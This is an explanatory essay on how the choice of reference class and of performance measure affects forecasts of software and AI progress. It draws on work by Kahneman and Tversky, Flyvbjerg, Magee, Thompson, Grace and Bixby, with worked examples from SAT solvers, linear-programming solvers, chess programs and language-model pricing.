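# Choosing reference classes for forecasts of software and AI progress

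## What a reference class is and why the choice changes the forecast

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. An insurer, for example, prices a policy from the claims of similar customers. Forecasts of progress in software and artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on reference classes. To predict when a program will do a task with a hundredth of the computation it needs today, a forecaster has to project forward the speed at which some earlier technologies improved. Those technologies might be the whole of computing, software alone, AI alone, or only the AI systems of the past few years. They have improved at different speeds, so the predicted date depends on which class the forecaster chooses.

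In 1876 the English logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive (tubercular) Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs both to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of consumptives, and an actuary would almost certainly find a lower chance of survival for the consumptives. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class. He wrote in 1949 that anyone who wants the probability of a single future event must first place the event in a class, and that different classes will yield different probabilities.

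Like John Smith, a present-day language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) clearly belongs to several classes. It is a computer technology, a piece of software, a machine-learning system (one that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) and a member of a small family of recent language models. These classes have records of different lengths and show different rates of improvement.

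Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects not only frequentism, which defines an event's probability as its relative frequency in a class, but also versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations. These treat probability, respectively, as a share of equally possible cases, the support that evidence lends a claim, a physical tendency and a personal degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) uses his result to argue that degrees of belief do not remove the difficulty, because a belief still needs objective considerations to constrain it and somebody has to choose which ones. A forecaster who calls a date for some AI milestone "only my own estimate" therefore still has to choose a reference class. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*,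 making many predictions at once makes the problem easier, but purely statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case, and the future of AI is an individual case.

### The inside view and the outside view

The practical use of reference classes comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. For a publisher forecasting a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures for other novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, a habit Kahneman and Tversky called an "internal approach". In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called it the inside view and blamed it for over-optimistic forecasts. The outside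 view is instead a forecast based on the record of similar cases, though the phrase has since acquired wider meanings, according to *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong.

The inside view tends towards optimism because many individually unlikely mishaps can add up to a large chance of delay. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. With ten independent hazards at 7% each (invented figures), the chance of avoiding them all is about 48%.

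Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that pulls the expert's own estimate towards the average of the reference class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such predictions and the outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If the editor had instead used the same author's earlier books as the class, and these had sold 9,000 on average (again an invented figure), the corrected estimate would be 10,800. The class average has a weight of 1 − ρ, so the choice of class matters most where expert judgement is least reliable, as it may well be for forecasts of technology a decade or more ahead.

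An expert may object that a rule of this kind will almost never predict an outcome beyond everything yet observed. Kahneman and Tversky conceded this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly marking many ordinary ones as exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but a weaker one for a forecaster who has one technology to judge and no long run of cases over which the errors can balance. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, cite later research in which using base rates, the frequencies of outcomes in past cases, improved forecast accuracy.

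The best-known illustration is Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. In an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of this outside view "surely a fluke". He claims only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

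*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned the outside view into a planning method called reference class forecasting. The planner picks a class of similar past projects, finds the probability distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Of the 172 completed projects in the class for British roads, 40% had overrun their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A promoter willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun on a motorway estimated at £100 million should therefore budget £132 million. For rail, the same level of risk requires adding 57%. The paper put guided buses on wheels in the road class and guided buses on tracks in the rail class, so two bus schemes with the same £100 million estimate would receive budgets of £132 million and £157 million.

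In October 2004, reviewers applied the rail figure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh and estimated the cost at £400 million, against the promoter's £320 million. Under a sensible rule in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with robust evidence for the difference.

Software technologies make a much poorer reference class than roads. Flyvbjerg had many finished projects, each with a budget and a final cost that could be compared with the others. The technologies that might serve as precedents for AI are few, and most are still improving, so their records don't yet include a final outcome. Their progress is also linked, because chess programs, databases and language models all run faster when chips improve, and methods pass from one field to another. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a research agenda on forecasting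 AI, includes the question of whether advances in hardware encourage advances in software. If they do, ten software records that all rose with the same chips provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Flyvbjerg acknowledged that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Even for the cost of IT projects, he could offer only a range of 10% to 200%, with no probability distribution.

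### Broad classes and narrow classes

Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. Kahneman and Tversky had already seen that these demands conflict. In their example, a publisher forecasting a book's sales could compare it with all hardcover novels. There are plenty of sales figures for these, but the novels are too varied to help much in predicting this book's sales. The same author's books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book could easily sell more or less than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky suggested using books on the same topic as a compromise.

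A broad reference class gives a more precise average, but that average may not fit the technology being forecast. If cases are independent and equally variable, the uncertainty of their average falls with the square root of their number, so an average over 100 technologies is five times as precise as an average over four. Adding another hundred dissimilar cases does not help if the technology differs from the average. For AI, the class of all computing offers decades of data about things that may not behave like language models, while the class of recent language models offers closely related cases but only a few years of history. Partial pooling, a statistical method that combines a technology's own record with the average of its class, makes the choice of class matter less, but the forecaster still has to choose one.

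With enough outcomes, a forecaster can test the choice of reference class. Theising and colleagues, who call the conflict between size and similarity "fundamental", did this with data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each company, they built a class of firms that resembled it in one respect, such as an operating margin within one percentage point of its own during the previous ten years, and checked how well those firms' later sales growth matched the company's. Past operating margins proved a good basis for the classes. The method relies on the link between margin and growth staying much the same over time. Software has far fewer outcomes to test against, and those who place AI in a wider class disagree with those who treat it as its own category about whether it still follows the patterns of earlier software.

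Some forecasts seem to have no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example, and thought the cost of developing a novel product was nearly as hard a case. For the product, they suggested forecasting the percentage by which costs would exceed the budget, which is easier to compare across industries than the costs themselves. Forecasters of technology do something similar when they compare the yearly proportional improvement of a disk drive and a sorting program, whose absolute performance has no common unit. Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to estimate England's share of a future market in urban transport systems, which was to start with England's present share across many advanced technologies, adjust for the long-term trend, and then ask how transport might differ.

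### Hardware progress, algorithmic progress and effective compute

A computer can get better at a task because its hardware or its software improves. Hardware progress is an increase in calculations per second, or per dollar, from better chips. Algorithmic progress comes from better methods, which improve performance on the same hardware or reduce the computation needed for the same performance. AI Impacts suggests isolating algorithmic progress by comparing a small modern chess program with an old one that used a similar amount of hardware. If the modern program wins, the difference in performance is roughly the improvement in the software.

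Many tasks can be done either with crude software on a lot of hardware or with good software on less. Because the two are roughly interchangeable, they can be combined into one measure, effective compute, which is the physical computation used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A system that uses ten times the computation of its predecessor, and a method that needs a quarter as much for the same result, has 40 times the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early version of this calculation, which multiplies a 300,000-fold rise in the computation behind the largest AI experiments by a 25-fold gain in efficiency through 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase.

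Physical computation grows when laboratories buy more chips as well as when hardware improves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a stylised estimate that effective compute for language models grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014, with slightly under two-thirds of the growth due to physical computation. Part of that share reflects higher spending. A forecaster who projects effective compute forward is therefore projecting budgets along with technology, and budgets can level off for reasons unrelated to chips or methods.

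Effective compute has other weaknesses as a measure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses it as a useful simplification but notes that it ignores the difference between calculations that can run side by side and those that must run in sequence. It also uses a single number for improvements that may be larger in big systems than in small ones. *GATE* also notes that methods may advance faster at making existing abilities cheaper than at producing new ones, which matters more for the choice of class. If so, falling costs for old tasks could be a poor guide to when a new ability will appear.

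### From a rate to a date

If performance multiplies by *g* each year, improving by a factor of *G* takes ln *G* / ln *g* years. The rates below are invented to show how much the waiting time depends on them.

| Invented rate | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times a year | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 27.4 years |
| 2 times a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
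| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |

Starting from January 2027, a 100-fold gain would arrive in early 2031 at the fastest of these rates and in the autumn of 2040 at the slowest. The gap is wider for larger gains. Errors in the rate shift the forecast date most when the rate is slow. For the 100-fold gain, going from 1.4 to 2 times a year shortens the wait by seven years, while going from 2 to 3 shortens it by less than two and a half.

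Published records differ by about as much as the invented rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain in language models over ten years with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Those totals work out to roughly 2.7 and 1.4 times a year. The algorithmic gain depends heavily on the size of the model. For a model whose training takes only 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, very little by present standards, the gain over the decade could be as small as 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year, which is slower than Moore's law.

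## Choosing what to measure and where the technology begins and ends

The measured improvement rate of language models depends on the size of the model, so a forecaster needs to fix the measure before choosing the reference class. Otherwise, the forecaster can pick whichever measure shows the fastest or slowest progress for each technology in the class, and an average of such mixed measures means very little. The forecaster's question usually determines which measure to use. For example, a company that wants to know when software will be cheaper than hired staff needs to measure the cost of work of a fixed standard. A regulator who wants to know when any program will be able to do something dangerous needs to measure the best performance available at any price.

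*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) recommended less ambiguous ways to choose which technology to study and how to measure it, then compared trends in 28 technologies. Most of the methods below come from this group of engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group worked mainly on hardware, and its methods fit software less well.

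### Grouping technologies by function

Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, group technologies by what they do. In 2006 they divided information technology into storage, transport and transformation, and in 2008 they applied the same three operations to energy. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, defined the matching measure of performance as output divided by input, for example bits per second per dollar. Such a measure is not tied to a particular device, so a data series can continue when one device replaces another.

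Koh and Magee found that information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year, and energy technologies by 3% to 13%. At 19% a year, a 100-fold gain takes about 26 years, and at 37% it takes less than 15. They saw no sudden jumps in capability when a new technology displaced an old one, and no clear sign that improvement was levelling off.

By contrast, researchers have often described series tied to a single component or product generation with S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then flatten. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, point out that most of these studies cover short periods. In one well-known case the flattening was limited to individual firms, and in another it did not last. In a talk, Magee showed how far such a curve can underestimate progress. He fitted a logistic curve, the usual formula for an S-curve,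 to the data behind Gordon Moore's original prediction about chips and got a ceiling below 10,000. By the time of the talk, the technology had reached about a billion. Moore had also, probably without knowing it, extended a functional trend that was already some 50 years old and had begun long before the integrated circuit.

The functional approach does not guarantee a constant rate of progress, though. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray plotted one measure of computing (operations per second times bits per operation, divided by price) from 1890 onwards. It doubled every seven years before transistors (about 10% a year), every 2.3 years in the era of discrete electronics (about 35%), and every year from 1985 (about 100%). A forecaster in 1985 who fitted a single rate to the whole record would have badly underestimated progress in the 1990s, even though the function had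 stayed the same.

Grouping by method still makes sense when the question is about the method. For example, a series that begins with mechanical calculators is of little use for forecasting whether larger neural networks of the current design will keep improving.

### Where a technology begins and ends

The same group of researchers introduced the technology domain to draw boundaries more exactly. *Technology Structural Implications from the Extension of a Patent Search Method* (Benson and Magee, 2014) describes a domain as a set of artifacts that perform one generic function using one recognisable body of knowledge. Algorithms and processes count as artifacts, so software can qualify. A battery and a memory chip are in different domains because their functions differ. An optical disc stores information, as a memory chip does, but it is in a separate domain because it rests on different science.

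Benson and Magee deliberately left the breadth of a domain open. Semiconductors can be a domain, and so can one type of industrial 3D printer. A forecaster using their definition has to state the boundaries of a class and decide how wide to make it.

To test the boundaries between domains, they assigned about 500,000 American patents to 28 domains. Of the 378 pairs of domains, 225 had no patents in common. Yet about 90% of the citations in a domain's patents were to patents outside that domain. Two domains can therefore contain separate inventions and still improve for the same reasons.

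None of the 28 domains is a kind of program. Chess programs seem the easiest to fit because they have a clear function, which is to turn a position into a move. The knowledge behind them has changed more than that function has. Most programs balance looking ahead through possible moves against judging the positions that result. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, note that AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, relies much more on judging positions, which it learned to do by playing against itself. A strict reading of "domain" would make AlphaZero the start of a new one, with a record of less than ten years, while a loose reading would place it in a domain that goes back to the 1950s.

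This difficulty is greater for machine translation. Its function has stayed the same for decades, while its methods moved from hand-written grammatical rules to statistics drawn from translated texts, and then to neural networks. The definition would split this history into three domains, but a forecaster of translation quality should probably keep one series, as Koh and Magee did for storage.

Large language models present the opposite problem. They share a body of knowledge but have many functions. One model can translate a letter, correct a program and answer a chemistry question. "Turning text into text" covers all of these but has no single measure of performance, so it is more workable to treat each job as a separate domain. A forecaster can then draw on decades of earlier translation software when forecasting translation, but has much less history to draw on for software repair, and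 may need a different reference class for each job.

### What each measure does to a trend

For hardware, the choice among sensible measures matters little. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) draws on 71 measures for 28 domains and notes that performance per dollar and performance per unit of volume give similar yearly rates of improvement. Software performance is often measured by a test score or a ranking instead of a physical quantity that can double many times over, such as storage capacity, and the choice of measure can then change the apparent trend a great deal.

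*Cost at fixed performance* is the easiest measure to compare across technologies. It falls by some factor each year, has no obvious floor, and means the same for a sorting program as for a chess program. However, it only describes abilities that already exist. *Performance at fixed cost* shows what a user with a given budget can get, but the result depends on the units used to measure performance.

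A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so progress appears to slow as the score approaches that limit. The measured rate of progress also depends on whether the forecaster tracks correct answers or errors. When a program goes from 98% to 99% correct, its accuracy rises by about 1% while its errors fall by half.

*Elo ratings* rank players of chess and other games by their results against one another. Under the usual formula, a player who is rated *d* points above an opponent can expect a score of

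1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, so it makes no sense to express a gain as a percentage. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average. This is 1.9% of a rating of 2,000 and 1.3% of a rating of 3,000, but the improvement over the previous year's programs is the same in both cases.

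### How steady gains depend on exponential growth in computing

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They then estimated how much performance rose each time computing power increased tenfold.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
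| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | −0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that find oil | +43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, equal steps in performance required equal multiples of computing power. If *y* is performance and *C* is computing power, the relationship is

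*y* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *C*

When *C* multiplies by a constant *g* every year, *y* changes by a constant amount, *b* log<sub>10</sub> *g*, every year. The computing power of the American weather service grew by about 48% a year. With *b* equal to −0.33, the three-day error should shrink by about 0.056°F a year, and it fell at close to that pace, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. A chart of those errors looks like slow, steady progress, although the computers became millions of times more powerful.

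This pattern arises for practical reasons. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program that looks four turns ahead must consider 10,000 sequences, and one that looks six turns ahead must consider a million. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions requires eight times the computation.

A linear trend in performance can therefore flatten when growth in computing power slows, even if nothing has changed in the field itself. If the weather service's computing power grew by 20% a year instead of 48%, the yearly improvement would drop by more than half. If computing stopped getting cheaper, each further third of a degree would cost ten times as much as the one before. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields for this reason.

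Thompson and colleagues' estimates of how much computing contributed are less secure. Programmers were improving their methods during the same years, and a calculation that includes only computing power will attribute some of the gains from better methods to computing. They reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results, but such experiments do not establish how much of the historical gain came from it. For chess, they leave only 12% of the variation to everything else, including better algorithms. Yet they also cite a study according to which a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. This comparison suggests a much larger role for software than 12%. The protein-folding estimate rests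 on only five observations, and the oil estimate rests on a single company.

The units also explain part of the contrast Thompson and colleagues draw between their results and the power laws common in economics. Elo ratings measure odds on a logarithmic scale. In chess, ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of success against a given opponent by about four, so performance measured in odds follows a power law.

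### The price of AI as a worked example

The cost of using a language model can follow different trends depending on whether it is measured per token, per attempt or per completed task. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and prices per token have fallen steeply. But a user pays for all the tokens a task takes, including those used in failed attempts. Suppose that the price per token falls to a tenth, that a newer model uses 20 times as many tokens on each attempt, and that its success rate rises from 40% to 80% (all invented figures). Each attempt then costs twice as much, but a task takes half as many attempts on average, so the average cost of a completed task stays the same.

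In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price per token between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score had fallen, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

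The cost fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year for the science questions and 11.7 for the mathematics. For software repair the central estimate was 4.7, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 would mean the cost rose.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, had earlier found that prices per token at a fixed level of performance were falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. Newer models use more tokens, especially those that reason at length. Epoch's data began earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and it included far fewer models. The rate also depended on the level of performance in Gundlach and colleagues' own data, where costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

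They also tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they put the contribution at about threefold a year. That estimate covers only models that advanced the frontier of score and price. When they included all open-weight models, the science-question data showed no clear fall in cost. They suggest that developers of the other models often had different goals, such as speed. Forecasters have nevertheless begun to rely on the threefold estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats inference efficiency, the efficiency of running a trained model, as the ideal measure. Its estimate of efficiency progress gives these price declines half the weight and three other measures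 a sixth each.

Over the same period, the cost of using the best model available at each date rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price per token at fixed performance (Epoch AI) | falls 10 to 1,000 times |
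| Cost of reaching a fixed test score | falls about 5 to 10 times |
| The same, from better algorithms alone | falls about 3 times |
| Cost of running the best model on a test | rises 3 to 18 times |

When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, about half of the measured progress on the science test disappeared. They estimate that a model scoring 50% would be followed a year later by one scoring about 79% if costs could rise, but only about 66% if they could not. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software repair.

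The cost of reaching a fixed score is the right series for forecasting when companies will find AI cheap enough to adopt for a job it can already do. It would be misleading for forecasting when AI will first do something new, because the best models have been getting more expensive to use.

### Tests for a usable measure

A usable measure must keep the same meaning over time, which is hard to achieve even in fields with good records. The chess ratings that Thompson and colleagues collected come from games against humans until 2006 and games between computers after that, so a point gained in 2010 may not equal a point gained in 1990. In oil exploration, companies drilled the easier sites first, and BP's success rate with a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year. The raw success rate therefore did not show most of the technical progress. *Back to Bits* (2025) reports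 that the US Department of Commerce adopted a measure of computing performance in 2022 and soon revised it, because nobody had a principled way to compare operations on numbers of different sizes. The paper proposes a unit based on how much information a computation carries from its inputs to its outputs. For software, the safest solution is to run old and new programs on the same tasks.

The measure also needs room to rise. Because percentage scores flatten near the top, Gundlach and colleagues converted them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which has no upper limit. The conversion straightens the curve but doesn't add information that the test lacks. On a test with 200 questions, a gain of one unit of log-odds means about 46 more correct answers for a model that starts at 50%, but only about six for a model that starts at 95%. A few badly written questions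 could hide the second gain. The same limit applies to protein folding, where a program that already scores 90 could not continue the historical trend through even two more tenfold increases in computing. Time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete, have no fixed ceiling in principle.

Finally, the measure must exist for every member of the class, and in software this requirement rules out more candidates than the other two. Singh and colleagues say that researchers have rarely, if ever, recorded software performance over long periods, so they estimate improvement rates from patents instead. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing power figures from only five. The programs with good records tend to be those that competed in tournaments or were run on standard tests, and people usually set these up for problems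 on which they expect progress. A class of only these programs may therefore improve faster than software in general.

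## How fast software outside modern AI has improved

Old programs still run, which makes software progress easier to measure than progress in most technologies. A researcher can run the 2000 and 2020 versions of a program on the same computer, give them the same problems and compare the times. Any difference comes from the software, since the computer is the same. Running one version on an old and a new computer shows the gain from hardware.

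### How to separate software gains from hardware gains

The complete test needs four runs. The times in this example are invented.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| New program | 50 seconds | 1 second |

The new program is 20 times as fast as the old one on the old computer, but 100 times as fast on the new computer. This can happen when a modern program relies on large memories or many processor cores, which old computers lacked. Together, the new program and new computer are 1,000 times as fast as the old pair. That gain splits equally well into 20 from software and 50 from hardware, or into 100 from software and 10 from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same weight, software accounts for 43% of the gain in the first split and 67% in the second. Anyone who reports a single split has picked one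 of these or averaged them.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared how much software and hardware had improved SAT solving. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, a task that comes up in checking chip designs. They ran solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a 2019 computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with 1.5 gigabytes. If the new solvers on the old computer did better, software had improved more than hardware. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

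They also warned that a practical comparison like this can rarely be complete, because there are so many possible combinations of solvers, computers and problems. They had to leave out problems that the old solvers or the old computer could not handle at all, and software may have improved most on those.

### Grace's survey of six domains

The first broad survey was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Grace collected records for SAT solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling software, and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. These percentages compare logarithms, so if hardware made a task 100 times faster, better algorithms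 made it another 10 times faster at 50% and another 100 times faster at 100%.

Her best data came from competitions in which SAT solvers ran on known hardware. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by about 19% a year, so solvers became roughly 1.2 times as fast each year. Among these problems, solving times fell by 24% a year for those that had first taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% for those that had taken less than a second. For randomly generated problems, the yearly fall was 12% or 29%, depending on which part of the range of times she compared. Her summary gives a range of 5% to 15%, which is lower than the figures in her tables.

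Records compiled to illustrate progress look very different. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva listed one formula that took about 30 minutes to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. But his lists also include a formula that no solver had solved within the time limit by 2008. It is unclear what hardware produced these times. Grace advises relying more on competitions than on retrospective lists, and more on problems chosen before the progress happened than on those chosen afterwards.

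For the other domains, hardware was harder to separate out:

- *Go* programs gained about one rank, or stone, a year for three decades. Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less beyond it, which fits with hardware having supplied about half of the gain.
- *Factoring* records grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. The processor time behind the records had also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, so Grace could not say how much better methods had contributed.
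- *Physics simulations* seemed to owe about half of their progress to hardware, but the main source was a report that argued for funding such simulations and probably chose examples that showed rapid progress. In one case, the simulation of magnetic materials, faster computers contributed a factor of 1,000 between 1970 and 1995 and better methods a factor of 10 million.

The range of 50% to 100% therefore rests mainly on noisy chess estimates, Go, and a few simulations that advocates selected. Grace described her report as a collection of first glances. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range "with low confidence" and notes that nobody had updated it since 2013.

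Grace's machine-learning data are now only of historical interest, because they end just as neural networks were taking over the field. They show percentage accuracy in speech recognition, translation and vision rising more and more slowly. Grace quotes a 2012 working paper in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that software for vision and language tended to reach a plateau well below human ability. She also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on an image-recognition contest in October 2012 in which one team reached an error rate of 15% while everyone else was at 25%. A forecaster who used the record of machine learning as a reference class in 2013, and projected the plateau forward, would have been badly wrong within a few years.

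### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The most famous figure for software progress comes from linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies constraints such as a factory's capacity. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms, and credits the figures to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin.

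The factor of 43,000 appears to come from a test by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. The slides of his talk *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) describe a planning problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on this problem using a computer with a 2-gigahertz processor, and it ran for 29.8 days. On the same type of computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version.

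The figure of 82 years seems to have been calculated, because it is almost exactly 29.8 days multiplied by the factor of 1,000 for processors. Probably nobody ran the problem on a computer from 1988, and few machines of that time could have held it in memory. The software factor was measured on modern hardware, but the hardware factor is a round estimate.

Each year, software doubled in speed and processors became about 1.6 times as fast. According to Bixby's slide, the new versions still used the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. "Better algorithms" here therefore seems to mean better ways of carrying out an old method.

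A single problem can mislead, and Grace thought it very likely that someone had chosen this problem because it showed a large speed-up. Bixby (2009) gives a less dramatic example from a next-day planning application. The 1988 version of CPLEX took more than 40 hours, the 1994 version 18 minutes and the 2004 version 12 minutes. The total gain was at least 200-fold, almost all of it in the first six years.

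The speedup also depends on the size of the problem. Between 1988 and 2002, CPLEX became four times as fast on a military airlift problem with 2,953 constraints and about 1,700 times as fast on a version with 114,944 constraints. Those gains average about 10% and 70% a year.

The interval from 1988 to 2003 also happens to cover almost only the years when linear-programming software improved quickly. According to Bixby, people in the mid-1980s thought this software had progressed about as far as it could. The large gains came soon afterwards, but by 2015 he was reporting little progress since 2004.

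### Larger sets of problems

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start of the century with ones from about 2020 on many problems. Hardware became about 20 times faster on average. They estimated that better algorithms made solvers about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. Over 20 years, that is about 16% a year for hardware, 12% for linear programming algorithms and 22% for mixed-integer programming algorithms.

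A forecaster in 2001 who expected linear-programming software to keep doubling in speed every year would have predicted a gain of more than 500,000-fold by 2020. Koch and colleagues found an average gain of ninefold. The comparison is not exact, because the problems differ. Koch and colleagues also say that their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, since modern programs solve within seconds many problems that the old ones could not handle. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

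Mixed-integer programming has the longest record of fast improvement. Bixby ran successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 real customer problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each, and found that the 2007 version was 29,530 times as fast as the 1991 version. Later versions of Gurobi added a factor of 38.6 by 2015. Together, these gains multiply to a speedup of more than a million times, or about 1.8 times a year. When Bixby presented these results, the latest software on a 1991 computer would have been about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on the latest computer.

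That rate is far above the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found, partly because of how Bixby selected problems. He removed 559 as too easy, which raises the average if solvers improve faster on harder problems, as they did in most of Grace's SAT data. He also kept problems that the old versions could not finish within the time limit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also notes that the benchmark's designer was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. However, the time limit probably made the result too low, because an old solver that would have needed a year was counted as needing about eight hours.

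The speedups Bixby recorded were also less steady than their average suggests. Since the 1950s, researchers had been publishing on cutting planes, a way of ruling out solutions that are not whole numbers. Commercial solvers made little use of this work until 1998, when CPLEX's developers put many of the old ideas into one release, which Bixby labels "Mined Theoretical Backlog". That release produced the largest jump in the series. A forecaster in 1997 would have seen no sign of this jump in the trend, although the unused ideas had already been published in journals.

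### Chess programs and compilers

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades before Grace's survey. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings show why programs should be compared on equal hardware. The top rating on its list jumped at the end of 2008, when the association moved to faster computers and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. That list alone doesn't show which change caused the jump. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped at about that time, so the program must have caused part of it. Grace estimated that the new computers added about 120 points to the average program.

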